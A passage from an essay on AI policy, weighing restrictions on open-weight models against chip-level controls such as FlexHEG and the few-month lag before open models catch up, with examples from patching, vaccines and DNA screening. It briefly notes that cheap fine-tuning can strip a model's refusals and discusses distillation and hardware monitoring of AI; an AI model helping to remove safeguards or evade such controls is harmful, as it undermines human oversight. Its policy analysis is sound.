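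The House report recommends that America build up its own open-weight models, which is Uren's favourite of its recommendations. This would reduce dependence on China and ease worries about hidden influence. It wouldn't give anyone more control over downloaded copies, because neither Amazon's Ergo nor Moonshot's K3 can be recalled.

### Whether restrictions drive people out of sight

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions may make AI less visible without making it much safer. If people can't get a model through supervised channels, he expects some to use unofficial copies, depend more on foreign cloud companies or switch to providers outside Western rules. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would suffer most.

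His evidence is suggestive but indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that export controls create a black market in hardware. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. People do evade restrictions, but neither example shows how many would have obeyed them, or whether those who evaded them did more harm as a result.

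Suppose a country has 1,000 users of a model. Of these, 800 rent it from local providers that keep logs, and 200 run it on their own machines. After the country bans the model, 600 of the renters switch to a permitted one, 150 go to foreign providers and 50 buy hardware to run it themselves. The number of users has fallen from 1,000 to 400, but the number that authorities can't see has doubled from 200 to 400. The ban has helped if most of the dangerous users were among the 600 who switched models, but made things worse if they were among the 200 who moved out of sight. Nobody seems to have measured the real numbers.

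The example also shows that the argument applies much better to some restrictions than to others. Banning local providers from running a model destroys useful records, but removing the weights from a hub barely reduces what authorities can see, because they already couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies. Gomes himself expects less displacement if a government offers a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

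### Controls built into chips

Gomes prefers instead to let models circulate and build the controls into the chips that run them. He draws on a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would add a secure processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could check how people used the chip, report the result without revealing their data, and enforce rules that its overseers could update.

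Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain amount of computing. Models near the frontier would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could secretly make extra copies. Chips would also have to provide regular proof of compliance or lose some of their functions. An offline chip could carry a licence that expired unless renewed.

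This would restore some of what a host can do, but mostly for future hardware. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would keep working for years with few or no such controls. The 20 or so chips that K3 needs are already in data centres around the world. He compares the transition to the phasing out of leaded petrol, which took years but worked because new products had to meet the standard. A gradual transition makes sense for slow, cumulative harm, but it is less reassuring if one group with old chips could cause a disaster.

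The technology isn't ready for frontier models either. Most existing systems for secure computing run on ordinary processors, and Gomes cites tests on DeepSeek models in which graphics chips were on average twelve times as fast. Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would have to cooperate, and governments would have to agree on who sets the rules. Gomes thinks getting people to adopt the system would be harder than building it, and he proposes an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors.

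His first rule has the same gap he criticises in the EU's AI Act, whose thresholds miss cheap alterations. A chip that records only large training runs wouldn't record someone spending $200 to remove a model's refusals, and a much lower threshold would mean monitoring everyone who fine-tunes a model. His second rule would make models much less open, because people could no longer copy and run them wherever they liked. The Brazilian government might reasonably question whether a chip that needs regular permission to work gives it more independence than renting a model from America.

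### Using the lag to prepare

Other writers would put less effort into controlling models and more into making society harder to hurt. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that capabilities will spread as costs fall. She says governments should therefore prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

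In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make society fragile, because a single leak or failure could undo the policy. They recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whichever model an attacker uses. For example, email filters can block a fraudulent message without anyone knowing which program wrote it.

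Tse and colleagues decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish by weighing what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it against society's resilience, meaning how much harm society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous this year might therefore become acceptable once hospitals have repaired their networks and DNA companies screen their orders.

Scott Alexander's case for waiting, on Astral Codex Ten, also depends on the lag, which he puts at about six months, and on small disasters prompting governments to act before large ones happen. He cites 11 September and Covid as evidence that people resist preparing for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt them. He also finds that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, since the median attack on Wikipedia's list of those by non-state groups killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective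 long before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks governments' warning will probably come from an attack that kills very few people.

He responds to the worry that attacks are too rare to give any warning by arguing that AI would probably make them more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should alarm governments. But governments might respond to hacking by securing computers while doing nothing about biological threats. The Counterfactual also gives a reason to doubt that attackers' past incompetence is a good guide to what future attackers could do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motivation when it tried to use anthrax in 1993, but it chose the wrong strain. A model that gives expert advice could correct that kind of mistake.

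### Whether four months is long enough

Recent estimates put the lag at about four months, or 120 days, which is shorter than Alexander assumes. For hacking, defenders could use a new hosted model to search their software for flaws, write repairs and get people to install them before a similar model became available for download:

time left for installing repairs = lag + early access − time to find and repair the flaws

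Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If repairs took that long and defenders had no early access to the hosted model, only 30 days would be left to install them before the open model arrived. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to install half the available repairs for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% remained unrepaired after a year. So after 30 days, more than half of the vulnerable systems would probably still be exposed. If defenders got the hosted model 60 days before everyone else, they would have 90 days to install repairs, and well over half of the systems might be safe.

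Microsoft released a repair for supported versions of Windows 59 days before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but the malicious program still spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. A four-month warning would have given those hospitals enough time to install the repair, but it would have helped only if they had acted on it. AI might now help people write and test repairs faster, but it also helps attackers study a published repair to work out what flaw it fixes.

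The buffer would last longer if open models fell further behind. Anthropic said in October that new defences had reduced the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent, according to Zhou. The company warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other companies did the same. Even a longer lag would begin again with each new generation of models, so the time it provides would have to be used well each time.

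A vaccine takes much longer to produce. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost eleven months later. An international campaign now aims to cut this time to 100 days, which would fit within the four-month lag, though making and giving billions of doses would take longer.

During the lag, people can tell that open models will soon be able to help design a pathogen, but not which pathogen someone will choose. That uncertainty is a bigger problem than speed, because scientists generally can't begin a vaccine against an unknown virus until they have its sequence, which may be after the first people fall ill. Governments could therefore only use the lag to build defences that work against many diseases, such as DNA screening, better ventilation and stocks of protective masks.

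Governments have been slow to act even on DNA screening. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the federal screening framework within 90 days. In late October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) was still asking the White House to release the new version. Almost six months had passed, longer than the four months that open models now take to catch up with closed ones, even though companies already knew how to do the screening.
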